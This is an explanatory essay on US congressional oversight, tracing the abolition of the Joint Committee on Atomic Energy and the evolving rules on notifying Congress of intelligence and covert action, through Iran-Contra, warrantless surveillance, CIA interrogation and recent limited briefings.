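In 1974 Congress weakened the committee in several ways. In July Symington introduced a bill that would have required the JCAE's senators to report to the Senate twice a session on nuclear energy, weapons and policy. The committee unanimously replaced it with the annual-report bill that Hosmer defended, which covered both houses and called for open sessions and unclassified material as far as possible. The committee sent the bill with a long list of the hearings and publications it already provided. The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974), which advised President Gerald Ford to sign, noted that many members of Congress still felt "inadequately informed." The AEC did not object to the bill but considered its purposes "already amply served." The bill became law in December.

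In October Ford signed a law that abolished the AEC and divided its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which would license reactors, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which would run research and production. According to a history quoted by Atomic Insights, a website about nuclear power, reformers had to "disarm" the JCAE before they could properly establish the research agency, because the committee had traditionally hampered reorganizations that might slow atomic development. Also in October, the House assigned its Interior Committee to review non-military nuclear energy. A select committee under Richard Bolling, a Missouri Democrat, had recommended going further and taking civilian nuclear power away from the JCAE altogether.

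The Interior Committee used its new role to hold hearings, and the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs' *Oversight Hearings on Nuclear Energy* (1976) records two days of testimony in February on safeguards in the nuclear industry. A few months later, the chairman of an Interior subcommittee was among the members who asked GAO to examine *Shedding Light on Facts About Nuclear Energy*, a pamphlet the AEC's successor had distributed before a California referendum on nuclear power. The JCAE no longer decided by itself which questions Congress would ask, but it also held hearings on the critics' charges that year. The first volume of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Investigation of Charges Relating to Nuclear Reactor Safety* (1976) runs to more than a thousand pages.

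Late in 1976 the public advocacy group Common Cause published a report, *Stacking the Deck*, which called the JCAE a "huckster for the nuclear power industry." Common Cause wanted Congress to abolish the committee. According to an article from the time, *Industry wins nuclear battles, but war goes on*, the group argued that the committee was possibly unconstitutional.

In January 1977 the Democratic majority in the House stripped the committee of its power over legislation. On March 31 the Senate passed a bill to abolish it. The House passed an amended version on August 5, the Senate accepted the changes the same day, and President Jimmy Carter signed the bill on September 20. The law divided the committee's files among the committees that took over its subjects. Those committees also inherited its right to borrow staff from government agencies, but they now had to pay for the staff and get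 written permission from another committee of their own house.

### Why the 1970s?

Capture, or advocacy, explains why people disliked the committee but not why it was abolished when it was. Its members had been at least as keen on nuclear power in 1955, when the committee was near the height of its influence.

*Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), a study of civilian nuclear power, gives a better account of the timing. A small group of institutions can run a policy in ways that strongly favor an industry, but people who lose there can appeal to other institutions, and the old arrangement can collapse quickly as the policy's public image changes. The sequence of events is consistent with this account. Critics who could not change the JCAE's priorities found allies on the Interior Committee and among House Democrats, and each new forum weakened the JCAE's claim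 to speak for Congress. Rival committees also stood to gain whatever jurisdiction the JCAE lost.

Public opinion mattered, even though most voters had not turned against nuclear power. In 1976 the industry's side won ballot measures in California and six other states. A few weeks after the last of those votes, the House majority acted against the committee. It was following the views of its liberal members, who wanted to slow nuclear development and pay more attention to public health and the spread of nuclear weapons.

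Most of the pressure on the committee came from the civilian side of the program, where people outside the government could see what was happening. Commercial reactors had owners, neighbors and public licensing hearings. The weapons program gave outsiders few such ways to notice problems and raise them. A joint committee that oversaw only secret weapons might have been just as devoted to its program and lasted much longer.

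### The 9/11 Commission's proposal

In July 2004 the commission on the September 11 attacks called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and suggested a joint committee modeled on the JCAE. It thought the existing intelligence committees lacked power, influence and the ability to sustain their work. Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004) reports that the commission expected resistance and offered the alternative of separate House and Senate committees, each controlling both authorization and appropriation. The JCAE had never controlled appropriations, so these committees would have had a power it lacked. The commission also wanted smaller committees whose members could serve indefinitely.

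Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill that would have kept Congress in session until both houses adopted one of the two arrangements. Senate leaders appointed 22 senators to study the commission's ideas. On October 9 the Senate changed some of its committees' powers but did not create a joint committee, and neither house included one in its intelligence reform bill.

Congress gave no single reason, but joint committees faced objections. Each house had spent decades taking back authority from joint committees, and the few that remained had almost no part in writing laws. "Nobody wants to serve on a joint committee," a senior Republican Senate aide told Roll Call, adding that one for intelligence would "weaken oversight, not strengthen it." The aide also did not think the JCAE had been very effective.

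The Congressional Research Service raised more specific doubts. Control of Congress was never split between the parties during the JCAE's lifetime, so nobody knew how a joint committee would work when it was. Members had deferred to the JCAE because few of them understood or cared about atomic energy, whereas nearly all of them cared about terrorism. Some might also fear groupthink in a single small committee with so much power. And the two intelligence committees already had the same legal right as the JCAE, in the same words, to be "fully and currently informed." The Service suggested that either they were not using this right properly or the wording had become less effective.

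## What must the executive tell Congress about intelligence and covert action?

For the CIA's first 27 years, no law set out what the agency had to tell Congress about its operations. When Congress later wrote the present rules for intelligence, it borrowed the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's right to be "fully and currently informed," according to a 2009 memo from Harvard's Belfer Center.

### Before 1974

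The CIA dealt with small subcommittees of the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees. Ten or twelve members of Congress had access to the agency's information at any one time, according to L. Britt Snider's *The Agency and the Hill*, a history the CIA published in 2008. Snider took part in much of what he describes, first as a lawyer for Senate investigators and later as the CIA's inspector general. Some members preferred to know little. Conner's *Intelligence Oversight* (1993) recounts that Senator Allen Ellender, who chaired one of the subcommittees, reportedly avoided the details of the CIA's budget because he might talk in his sleep.

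Members tended to hear about an operation when the CIA wanted their support. Over the years the agency briefed more than 50 senators on the war it ran in Laos from 1962, and it arranged visits there for Symington, who publicly called it "a secret war" in 1971. In 1970 President Richard Nixon ordered the CIA to keep the Marxist Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile, first with propaganda and then by arranging a military coup. But Snider found no sign in CIA records that anyone told the subcommittees about this effort.

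In February 1973 Symington asked Richard Helms, who had directed the CIA during the operation, whether it had tried to overthrow Chile's government or passed money to Allende's opponents. Helms denied both. He later argued that he did not have to disclose secrets to the Foreign Relations Committee, which had no authority over the CIA. The next year a new director, William Colby, described the propaganda campaign to a House subcommittee but told only its chairman about the coup attempt. Representative Michael Harrington read the transcript, as House rules allowed, and went to the press.

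### Hughes-Ryan and the two investigations

A covert action is an operation meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the US government's part in it. In December 1974 Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which barred the CIA from spending money on covert actions unless the president found each one important to national security. The president also had to report this decision, known as a finding, to the "appropriate committees" in a "timely fashion," but not necessarily in advance. At first these were the armed services, appropriations and foreign affairs committees in each house, six in all.

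The briefings were often cursory. Officials gave them orally to a chairman, the senior minority member and one or two aides, who could not tell their colleagues what they had heard. A former staff director of the Foreign Relations Committee described himself and the others briefed as "established eunuchs." Even so, notice of a 1975 program to arm two factions in Angola led one senator to look into it and Congress to cut off the money.

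Each house set up an investigation in 1975 in response to the news from Chile and press reports that the CIA had spied on Americans opposed to the Vietnam War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. Senator Frank Church's committee found that the CIA had carried out more than 900 major covert projects and several thousand smaller ones since 1961. Three-quarters of them had never been reviewed by anyone outside the agency. Church compared the CIA to a "rogue elephant," but Representative Otis Pike's committee concluded that it had been "utterly responsive" to the president and his national security adviser.

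If the agency is rogue, the president must be made aware of what it is doing, and Hughes-Ryan provided for that. If the agency is obeying the president, the duty to inform Congress has to bind the president as well. Pike's committee also recommended that Congress be notified within 48 hours of the start of any covert action.

### The intelligence committees and the 1980 act

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House followed in July 1977 by a vote of 227 to 171. Senators could serve on their committee for up to eight years and representatives on theirs for up to six, so that members would not grow too close to the agencies.

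The new committees brought to eight the number of committees entitled to hear about covert actions, which the CIA considered unworkable. Its deputy director told the House committee in 1978 that the law had left the agency's capacity for covert action "moribund." The committees agreed that one general finding could cover routine, low-risk work, while each riskier operation needed its own finding. They also accepted that they had no veto. Daniel Inouye, the Senate committee's first chairman, asked only to be told "before irrevocable actions are taken."

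President Carter did not give that notice for two operations in Iran. In January 1980 the CIA helped smuggle six American diplomats out of Tehran, where Canadian diplomats had been hiding them. Conner reports that Canada had insisted that Congress not be told, and that the committees heard about the finding more than three months after Carter approved it. In April a military attempt to rescue the remaining hostages failed, and the committees learned of that afterward too. Most members were understanding. Birch Bayh, who then chaired the Senate committee, suggested telling a smaller group next time, "so at least somebody in the oversight mechanism" would know.

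The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 reduced the number of committees the executive had to inform from eight to two, but gave those two a much broader right to information. All intelligence agencies now had to keep them "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant ones still being planned. For especially sensitive covert actions, the president could inform only eight congressional leaders, as Bayh had suggested. If he gave no advance notice, he had to inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why.

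Congress and the administration never agreed on the extent of the executive's duty to inform Congress. The duty applied only as far as it was consistent with the president's constitutional powers and with "due regard" for protecting intelligence sources and methods. The CIA's general counsel told the senators that this allowed the president, in rare cases, to give no one in Congress prior notice. Many members disagreed. Edward Boland, the House committee's chairman, said that the act left the Constitution as it had found it. Congress passed the act without resolving the ambiguity.

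### Iran-Contra

In December 1981 President Ronald Reagan signed a finding that authorized support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. The CIA briefed both committees. The administration maintained that it only wanted to stop Nicaragua from arming guerrillas in El Salvador, but the contras plainly hoped to overthrow the Sandinistas. In December 1982 Congress barred spending for that purpose through the first Boland Amendment, which the House had approved 411 to 0. A second finding, on September 19, 1983, added the aim of pushing the Sandinistas into negotiations, and Congress then capped the coming year's aid at $24 million.

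In early 1984 the CIA mined three Nicaraguan harbors. William Casey, its director, had mentioned the mining twice in hearings before the Senate Intelligence Committee, but the chairman, Barry Goldwater, was astonished to read about it in the Wall Street Journal. Casey had arguably informed the committee, but not "fully." He apologized and agreed to more detailed reporting procedures.

On October 12, 1984, Reagan signed a much stricter Boland Amendment. It banned support for the contras by the CIA, the Defense Department or any other "agency or entity engaged in intelligence activities." Congress allowed some humanitarian aid in 1985 and approved $100 million, including money for weapons, in October 1986.

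Between those dates the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president, kept the contras armed. It raised money from foreign governments and private donors, on the theory that the ban did not cover such fundraising. No finding authorized the work. Hughes-Ryan required findings only for the CIA's covert actions, and Reagan had extended the rule to other agencies, but only by executive order. Both committees asked repeatedly in 1985 and 1986 whether the government was behind the contras' weapons, and officials denied it.

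The same staff ran a second operation. From August 1985, with Reagan's approval, Israel sold American missiles to Iran in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. In November John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, learned that a CIA-owned airline had carried one shipment, and he demanded a finding. Reagan signed one on December 5 that approved the shipment retroactively and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. On January 17, 1986, he signed another that authorized direct American sales and again ordered the CIA not to tell Congress until he decided otherwise. Attorney General Edwin Meese later testified that he had expected Congress to be told once the hostages were free, but the finding contained no such condition.

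Several months after the January finding, Casey reportedly signed an agreement with the Senate committee's leaders to notify them before any continuing operation supplied significant military equipment for the first time (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

The duty to report had no part in exposing either operation. On October 5, 1986, the Sandinistas shot down a plane carrying ammunition to the contras and captured a crewman, Eugene Hasenfus. On November 3 a Lebanese newspaper revealed the arms sales. Casey described the CIA's role to the committees on November 21, more than eleven months after the first Iran finding and about fifteen after the first shipment. The next day Justice Department officials discovered a memorandum showing that profits from the sales had bought supplies for the contras.

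Special House and Senate committees investigating the Iran-contra affair reviewed 300,000 documents and interviewed 500 witnesses. They blamed "the failure of individuals to observe the law" rather than weaknesses in the law itself. That explanation is persuasive about the contras, because officials had set out to get around a ban that Congress had just tightened. It is less persuasive about Iran, because the 1980 act required notice "in a timely fashion" but set no deadline. The committees found that Reagan had not met this requirement, but in December 1986 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had advised that the phrase left the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell Congress.

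### The fight over 48 hours

The Senate tried to settle the question in March 1988, when it voted 71 to 19 to require notice within 48 hours, the limit Pike's committee had recommended. Reagan would have vetoed the bill, and the House, which could not have overridden him, never took it up.

President George H.W. Bush offered the committees a compromise in October 1989. He wrote that when he did not notify them before a covert action, he expected to do so "within a few days," and that he would base any longer delay on his constitutional powers. In return, the Senate committee dropped the 48-hour rule. Bush still refused to sign the resulting bill in November 1990. He objected mainly to a clause that would have counted merely asking a foreign government or private person to carry out a covert action as a covert action itself. He feared that foreign governments would stop discussing some subjects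 with American diplomats. Congress revised the bill, and he signed it on August 14, 1991.

### What the law now requires

The 1991 act repealed Hughes-Ryan and, with later amendments, remains in force as sections 3091 to 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. Section 3091 makes the president responsible for keeping the intelligence committees fully and currently informed, and for promptly reporting illegal intelligence activities. Section 3092 places a similar duty on the heads of agencies for spying, eavesdropping and other intelligence work that is not covert action. Agencies must also hand over material that either committee requests.

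Section 3093, the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, sets out what a finding must contain. The president must determine that the action supports "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and is important to national security. Most of the other conditions respond to Iran-Contra:

- The finding must be in writing. In an emergency the president may decide first, but must produce the written finding within 48 hours. Reagan had approved the first missile sales orally.
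- A finding cannot approve something that has already happened, as the one of December 5, 1985, did.
- It must name every agency with a significant role and disclose any plan to use outsiders to pay for the action or carry it out.
- It cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or any federal law.

These rules apply to every "department, agency, or entity" of the government, so the NSC staff can no longer claim to be exempt. A related section forbids any agency from spending money on a covert action before there is a finding.

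The president must report each finding to the committees in writing before the action begins, and must later report significant changes. The law still allows the president to tell only eight congressional leaders. When there is no prior notice, the president must still inform the committees "in a timely fashion." The 48-hour limit in the present law applies to writing the finding down, not to telling Congress.

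The members who negotiated the 1991 act recorded their view that "timely" meant within a few days. They also conceded that they could not stop a president from claiming a constitutional right to wait longer, as the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains. Robert Gates, Bush's nominee to run the CIA, said he would consider resigning if a delay went beyond a few days, but that assurance bound only him.

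Prior notice can let a committee bargain over a covert operation even without a veto. In 1988 Reagan signed a finding that authorized the CIA to help remove Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, by force if necessary. The Senate committee learned of the plan in time to object, and voted 13 to 1 to ask him to withdraw the finding because the operation might end in Noriega's death. In response, the administration promised to warn Noriega if it learned that groups working with the CIA planned to kill him. Bush later canceled the promise.

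### Traditional military activities

The legal definition of covert action excludes spying, ordinary law enforcement, and "traditional diplomatic or military activities," along with routine support for them. The law does not define a traditional military activity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), the usual test comes from the negotiators' report on the 1991 act. An American military commander must be in charge, the activity must relate to hostilities that are under way or expected, and the government must intend to acknowledge its role in the overall operation, though it can keep the particular activity secret.

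"Expected" hostilities can cover a wide range of work. The military uses the term "operational preparation of the environment" for activities such as scouting targets or building facilities in places where it may have to fight. It treats these as traditional military activities, which require no finding or notice to the intelligence committees. The Armed Services and Appropriations Committees oversee them instead, typically without advance notice. Members of Congress have complained that the military overuses the label and that some secret intelligence collection may escape proper scrutiny by either set of committees.

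The exception does not cover recruiting or training foreigners to support American military aims. This goes beyond routine support, and the 2019 edition of the same Congressional Research Service report treats it as covert action that requires notice.

Even the intelligence committees have disagreed about what separates traditional diplomacy from covert action. In 1994 Croatia asked the American ambassador whether the United States would object if Iranian weapons passed through Croatia to Bosnian Muslims, despite a United Nations embargo. He answered that he had "no instructions," and the shipments grew. The House committee considered his response traditional diplomacy. The Senate committee rejected that description but could not agree on whether it was covert action.

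### How much does "due regard" allow?

The 1991 act dropped the reference to the president's constitutional powers from the agencies' duty to report, but kept "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters." The committees have long read these words as allowing officials to limit how they share a secret, for instance by showing a document without leaving a copy, but not to withhold it.

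After President George W. Bush confirmed in December 2005 that the National Security Agency had been monitoring communications without warrants, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales relied on a broader reading of the "due regard" clause to defend briefing only a few members. Critics pointed out that the program was not a covert action and so did not qualify for the eight-leader exception.

The committees have the better textual argument. Another part of the law, in FindLaw's *General congressional oversight provisions*, bars officials from withholding information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. That provision would have little effect if "due regard" let an agency keep a program from the committees entirely. Gonzales's reading is easier to defend when officials tell some members but not others, because the law does not specify how they must deliver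 every report.

### Who enforces the duty?

The 1980 act had no criminal penalties, as Snider notes, and sections 3092 and 3093 have none today. A court later found that some CIA officers had given Congress false or misleading answers during Iran-Contra. Officials therefore face more legal risk if they answer a question dishonestly than if they never raise the subject.

The two sections also give a committee no way to take a dispute to a judge. The president and Congress have disagreed since 1980 about whether the Constitution permits a president to delay notice, and this law provides no procedure for settling the disagreement. Committees can complain, hold up nominations or reduce an agency's money, but must decide each time whether the dispute is worth pursuing. Officials sometimes ignore even a plain requirement. Congress ordered the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary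 of Defense to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. In its *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for fiscal year 2026, the Senate Intelligence Committee complains that they had not done so and that repeated inquiries had gone unanswered.

In that case the committees at least knew what was missing. Usually they depend on the agencies to tell them. Under the intelligence agencies' own directive, each agency decides which of its activities are significant enough to report, and generally has 14 days after that decision to report them. If an agency never decides that an activity is significant, the deadline never applies. Officials may also disagree about which rules apply. Secrecy News pointed out in 2009 that the new Director of National Intelligence had told senators the CIA's interrogation program was not a covert action, while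 a former CIA director said that it had begun as one.

Agencies can also fail to inform the committees by mistake. In its report on the intelligence authorization bill for 2008, the House committee disclosed that the agencies had recently failed to tell Congress about a "significant" covert action, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Not Told of Covert Action, Committee Complains*. The agencies said the failure was inadvertent, but the committee called it a violation of the law and said it was "deeply troubled."

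## What happens when only a few members are told?

Since 1980, presidents have been able to limit notice of an especially sensitive covert action to eight congressional leaders. This Gang of Eight consists of both parties' leaders in each house, plus the chair and ranking minority member of each intelligence committee. The arrangement resembles Stimson's briefings on the atomic bomb, but it includes the heads of two committees that have expert staff and legal powers. In practice, those members have had to attend briefings without their staff and could hardly use their committees' powers without explaining why.

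### What the eight may do

The president may limit notice of a covert action to the eight if this is essential to meet "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States." The law does not define these circumstances. Cumming (2006) concluded in *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service memorandum, that the president appears to have sole discretion to decide when they exist. The members who negotiated the 1991 act wrote that they meant operations so sensitive, or so dangerous to life, that as few people as possible should know about them. They expected the president to restrict knowledge of these operations just as tightly inside the executive branch.

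Like the full committees, the eight cannot veto a covert action. Its initial funding usually comes from a CIA contingency reserve, which Congress refills each year. The Congressional Research Service notes that the eight could urge the intelligence committees not to refill the reserve, but they would first have to tell the committees about the operation.

Jane Harman, a California Democrat, joined the group in 2003 as the ranking minority member of the House committee. In a letter to President George W. Bush, Harman (2006) complained that its members could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss what they heard with committee colleagues. No statute appears to impose these limits. The sponsors of the 1980 act expected the committees to write procedures under which the eight would decide when the full committees should hear about an operation. The committees' rules do not seem to contain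 such procedures, and members who took part say that any that exist came from the executive branch.

Both committees have a rule giving every member access to all papers the committee receives, but an oral briefing leaves no papers, so the rule doesn't help members who weren't briefed. Members probably accept the executive's conditions because they fear that officials would otherwise tell them less.

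In 2009 the House committee tried to let the committees, instead of the president, decide when to limit a briefing. President Barack Obama's advisers threatened a veto, and the House accepted the Senate's milder changes. Since 2010 the president has had to give the eight written reasons for limiting notice. Within 180 days the president must either open the finding to all members of the two committees or give the eight a new statement of reasons. In the meantime, the other committee members must receive a general description, so they know that a finding exists. The U.S. Code sets no limit on how often the president can renew the restriction, so it could last for years.

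### The Gang of Four

The Gang of Eight rule covers only covert action. For eavesdropping and other secret intelligence collection, agencies sometimes brief only the chair and ranking minority member of each intelligence committee, known as the Gang of Four. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* describes this as a custom with no basis in statute or in the committees' rules. The custom is older than the committees. Senator Bayh recalled that President Carter told him some things that Carter would not tell the whole committee. Bayh and Senator Goldwater kept some of these to themselves and passed others on.

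James Clapper, as nominee for Director of National Intelligence, told senators that the law gave him some latitude over how to inform them of very sensitive matters, but not over whether to inform them. Leon Panetta, nominated to run the CIA, promised to discuss with the committees' leaders when the other members should be told.

The custom protects the committees less than the covert action rule does, because the requirements for written reasons, a general description and a review after 180 days apply only to covert action. The Congressional Research Service says officials also brief the Gang of Eight on some sensitive activities that are not covert action, although the statute does not mention this.

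### Surveillance without warrants

In the weeks after the September 11, 2001, attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international communications without a court order. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally required one. One party to each communication had to be in the United States and the other linked to al-Qaeda or a related group. Bush renewed the program about every 45 days.

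The fullest public account is the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), for which the inspectors general of five agencies interviewed about 200 people. On October 25, 2001, White House officials and the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed the Gang of Four: Representatives Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi and Senators Bob Graham and Richard Shelby. Officials held 17 briefings for members of Congress and their staff before the press revealed the program in December 2005.

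Senator Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, became vice chairman of the Senate committee in January 2003 but first heard of the program on July 17, according to beSpacific's *AG, VP Issue Statements on Legal Underpinnings of Electronic Surveillance Program*. That day he handwrote a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney and kept a copy. Media Matters (2006) quotes the letter, in which Rockefeller said he was "neither a technician, nor an attorney" and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities" because he could not consult staff or counsel.

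Meanwhile, Justice Department lawyers new to the program were finding that parts of it had no adequate legal basis. In March 2004 James Comey, who was acting as attorney general while John Ashcroft was in the hospital, refused to approve those parts. On March 10 Cheney and other officials held an emergency meeting with the Gang of Eight and invited nobody from the Justice Department. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, said the leaders' consensus was that the program should continue. Pelosi, Rockefeller and Senator Tom Daschle later denied that there had been a consensus. The inspectors general did not interview the leaders, so their report does not settle the matter.

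That evening Gonzales and White House chief of staff Andrew Card went to Ashcroft's hospital room with the renewal papers. Ashcroft told them that Comey was in charge. Bush renewed the program the next morning without the department's approval. Comey and FBI director Robert Mueller prepared to resign, and on March 17 Bush modified some of the activities and stopped others that the department considered unsupported by law.

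The Justice Department's lawyers had forced these changes within a year of learning about the program. Unlike the members of Congress, they could read the legal opinions and compare them with what the NSA was doing. Before 2003 the department had been able to check little more than Congress could, because the White House had let only one lawyer in the department's Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, work on the program. The department's inspector general called this "extraordinary and inappropriate." Yoo argued that Congress had not clearly meant the 1978 act to restrict the president in matters of national security. He did not mention a section of the act that allowed surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after a declaration of war, which suggested that Congress had considered wartime and set a limit. A committee lawyer who could read the opinion would have had a good chance of noticing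 the omission.

### Did silence mean consent?

Rockefeller released his letter in December 2005, after Bush confirmed the program. Pat Roberts, the Kansas Republican who chaired the Senate committee, answered that a senator had "significant tools" for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness" was not one of them, according to The Washington Times (2005). In an interview excerpted in The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*, Cheney dismissed the letter as self-protection and said everybody in the crucial meetings had "signed up" to the program. Rockefeller said officials had never given members a chance to approve or disapprove.

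Hayden also recalled that nobody in the briefings ever suggested stopping the program. Their silence is weak evidence of agreement, because people who have just heard a technical presentation and are forbidden to discuss it with anyone are unlikely to demand an end to the program on the spot. The White House could still cite the briefings later as proof that Congress had known.

Harman said in February 2006 that Hayden had been ready to brief the full House committee on December 18, 2005, but Card had refused permission. The White House relented in May 2006, when Bush needed the Senate to confirm Hayden as CIA director. Both full committees received their first briefings on the NSA surveillance program on May 17, the day before Hayden's hearing. Roberts now said there was "no way we could fulfill our collective constitutional responsibilities" without knowing about the program, according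 to the Lawrence Journal-World's *First congressional briefings on NSA surveillance given*.

Officials also declassified a list of the earlier briefings, which showed that 31 members had attended at least one. According to Fox News' *Intel Panels Hear From NSA Director*, Pelosi attended four by June 2002 and then none until 2004. Officials gave 17 briefings in the first four years and about 32 in the next thirteen months, after the program became public.

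### Was the limited notice lawful?

Harman argued in a letter to Bush that briefing only a few members broke the law because the surveillance program was not a covert action. Two weeks later, Cumming wrote that the limited notice "would appear to be inconsistent with the law." Mike DeWine, an Ohio Republican on the Senate committee, also thought the Gang of Eight exception did not cover the program, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

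Peter Hoekstra, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House committee, disagreed sharply. In a letter from the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (2006), he accused the Congressional Research Service of bias. He argued that the law lets the president and the committees set their own reporting procedures, and that it requires officials to inform the committees but does not mention each member. He added that chairmen had long received reports on behalf of their committees.

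Hoekstra was right that the text does not name individual members. His third argument is weaker. A chairman who receives a report for a committee normally makes it available to the other members, but this time officials had forbidden the leaders to tell them. Cumming also pointed out that Congress accepted in 1980 that officials might withhold "certain sensitive aspects" of a collection program, but did not explicitly accept that they could hide the program's existence. The critics had the better case, though earlier committee leaders had weakened it by accepting limited briefings for years.

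### The CIA's interrogation program

On September 17, 2001, President Bush signed a document authorizing covert action by the CIA to capture and detain suspected terrorists. It did not mention interrogation. In August 2002, CIA officers repeatedly waterboarded a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, pouring water over his covered face to make him feel that he was drowning.

The CIA told the committees' leaders about its new interrogation methods the next month, briefing Goss and Pelosi on September 4 and Graham and Shelby on September 27. Exactly what it told them is still disputed, and there are no agreed minutes to settle the question. According to CIA records, the first briefing covered methods that officers had already used on Abu Zubaydah. Goss said he had understood this. Pelosi said in 2009 that the briefers had told her they were not using waterboarding, but she acknowledged that an aide had told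 her in early 2003 about its use. Graham did not remember hearing about waterboarding. When the CIA gave him four dates on which it had supposedly briefed him, he checked the notebooks where he logged his daily activities and found that three were wrong. The CIA accepted his correction.

The CIA briefed Roberts, Goss and Harman in February 2003. Harman, who had just become the House committee's ranking minority member, wrote to the CIA's general counsel, Scott Muller, on February 10. She asked whether the president had approved the interrogation methods as a matter of policy, and urged the agency not to destroy its videotape of Abu Zubaydah because it would be the best proof that the written record was accurate. Muller did not mention the tape in his reply. CIA officers destroyed the interrogation tapes in November 2005, and the public did not see Harman's letter until 2008. She had identified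 an important problem at a single briefing but had no way to take it to her committee.

The other members of the committees first heard about the interrogation methods on September 6, 2006, the day Bush publicly acknowledged the program. By then, 117 of the CIA's 119 known prisoners had entered its custody.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Dennis Blair, the nominee for Director of National Intelligence, told senators in 2009 that he did not consider this program or the NSA's surveillance a covert action. He said Gang of Eight procedures therefore should not have applied to either.

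### What the Senate found

The Senate committee began a full investigation in 2009 and published a summary of more than 500 pages in December 2014, after its staff had reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records. The committee concluded that the CIA had "actively avoided or impeded" congressional oversight. When Graham asked for more information in 2002, the agency did not respond, noting internally that he would soon leave the committee.

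The committee also found that much of what the CIA did tell Congress was wrong. The agency had wrongly said it held fewer than 100 prisoners. It had also cited 20 cases in which it said its methods had produced valuable intelligence, and the investigators found every claim wrong in some fundamental respect. Briefings for the full committee after September 2006 also contained errors, including Hayden's April 2007 testimony about how officers applied the methods. Telling more members did not by itself make the information accurate, but it meant that enough members and staff knew about the program to begin checking what the CIA had told the committee.

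In a June 2013 reply to a draft, the CIA admitted that it had managed the program badly at first and made some inaccurate statements, but denied that it had systematically and intentionally misled Congress. The agency and the committee's Republicans also objected that the staff had interviewed none of the officials involved. The staff had relied on documents and existing interview records, partly because a criminal investigation was under way. The lack of new interviews is a real weakness in judging what officials intended, but it matters less for the false statements themselves, which the staff could compare with the CIA's own cables.

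The investigation also led to a dispute over the committee's computers. The CIA had insisted that Senate staff read its records in a building it controlled in Virginia, on a network it had set up. There the staff found an internal CIA review that, according to the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, supported some of their conclusions. In January 2014 CIA employees searched the staff's side of the network to find out how the staff had obtained the review. Feinstein said in a Senate speech that the search might have violated the Constitution.

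The CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files or helped others do so. He also found no factual basis for the agency's criminal referral against the Senate staff. The CIA's director, John Brennan, apologized to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department brought no charges against either side, and a review board that Brennan appointed recommended no discipline.

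### Leaks, speed and lives

Officials give three main reasons for telling only a few members: every additional person might leak, some operations move too quickly for wide consultation, and a disclosure could get people killed. The 1980 rescue of American diplomats from Tehran is a good example of all three. It depended on a cover story, and the escape had to stay secret only briefly. A senior Republican on the Senate committee said "To hell with the Congress" at the time, arguing that telling more people would endanger more lives.

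Members of Congress do leak secrets. Harrington went to the press about Chile in 1974 after reading secret testimony. But the surveillance program reached the newspapers at least partly through the executive branch. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later said he had called the New York Times about it. The members who knew had kept the secret for four years. When Hayden received Bush's first authorization, he explained it to 80 or 90 people in an NSA conference room. The two intelligence committees together had fewer than 40 members, so briefing all of them would have only modestly increased the number of people who knew.

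The need to act quickly cannot justify telling only a few members for years about programs that lasted more than five years. Protecting lives is a better reason to withhold an agent's name or the time of a raid than to hide a program's existence and legal basis.

Supporters of limited notice also argue that the leaders can take their concerns to the president or cut off the money. Rockefeller raised his concerns in a letter to Cheney in 2003, but Bush changed parts of the surveillance program the next year because of the Justice Department's objections, not Rockefeller's. To cut off money, a leader needs the votes of colleagues who do not know the reason for the cut. By contrast, the whole Senate committee knew about the 1988 plan against Noriega, and its objection led Reagan to make a concession.

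### One party hears first

Recent disputes have mostly concerned military operations. Such operations usually fall outside the covert action law, so advance notice to the Gang of Eight is a custom that presidents can ignore.

In June 2025, American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites in Iran. Republican leaders heard about the attack beforehand, but the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, did not. The White House said it had called the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, before the strike but could not reach his House counterpart, Hakeem Jeffries, until afterward.

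That October the administration briefed a group of Republican senators, but no Democrats, on its strikes against boats it suspected of carrying drugs. Warner said in a statement that withholding the legal justification from half the Senate was indefensible and dangerous.

On January 3, 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without advance notice to congressional leaders. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said notice was impossible for that kind of mission, and President Donald Trump said Congress would leak.

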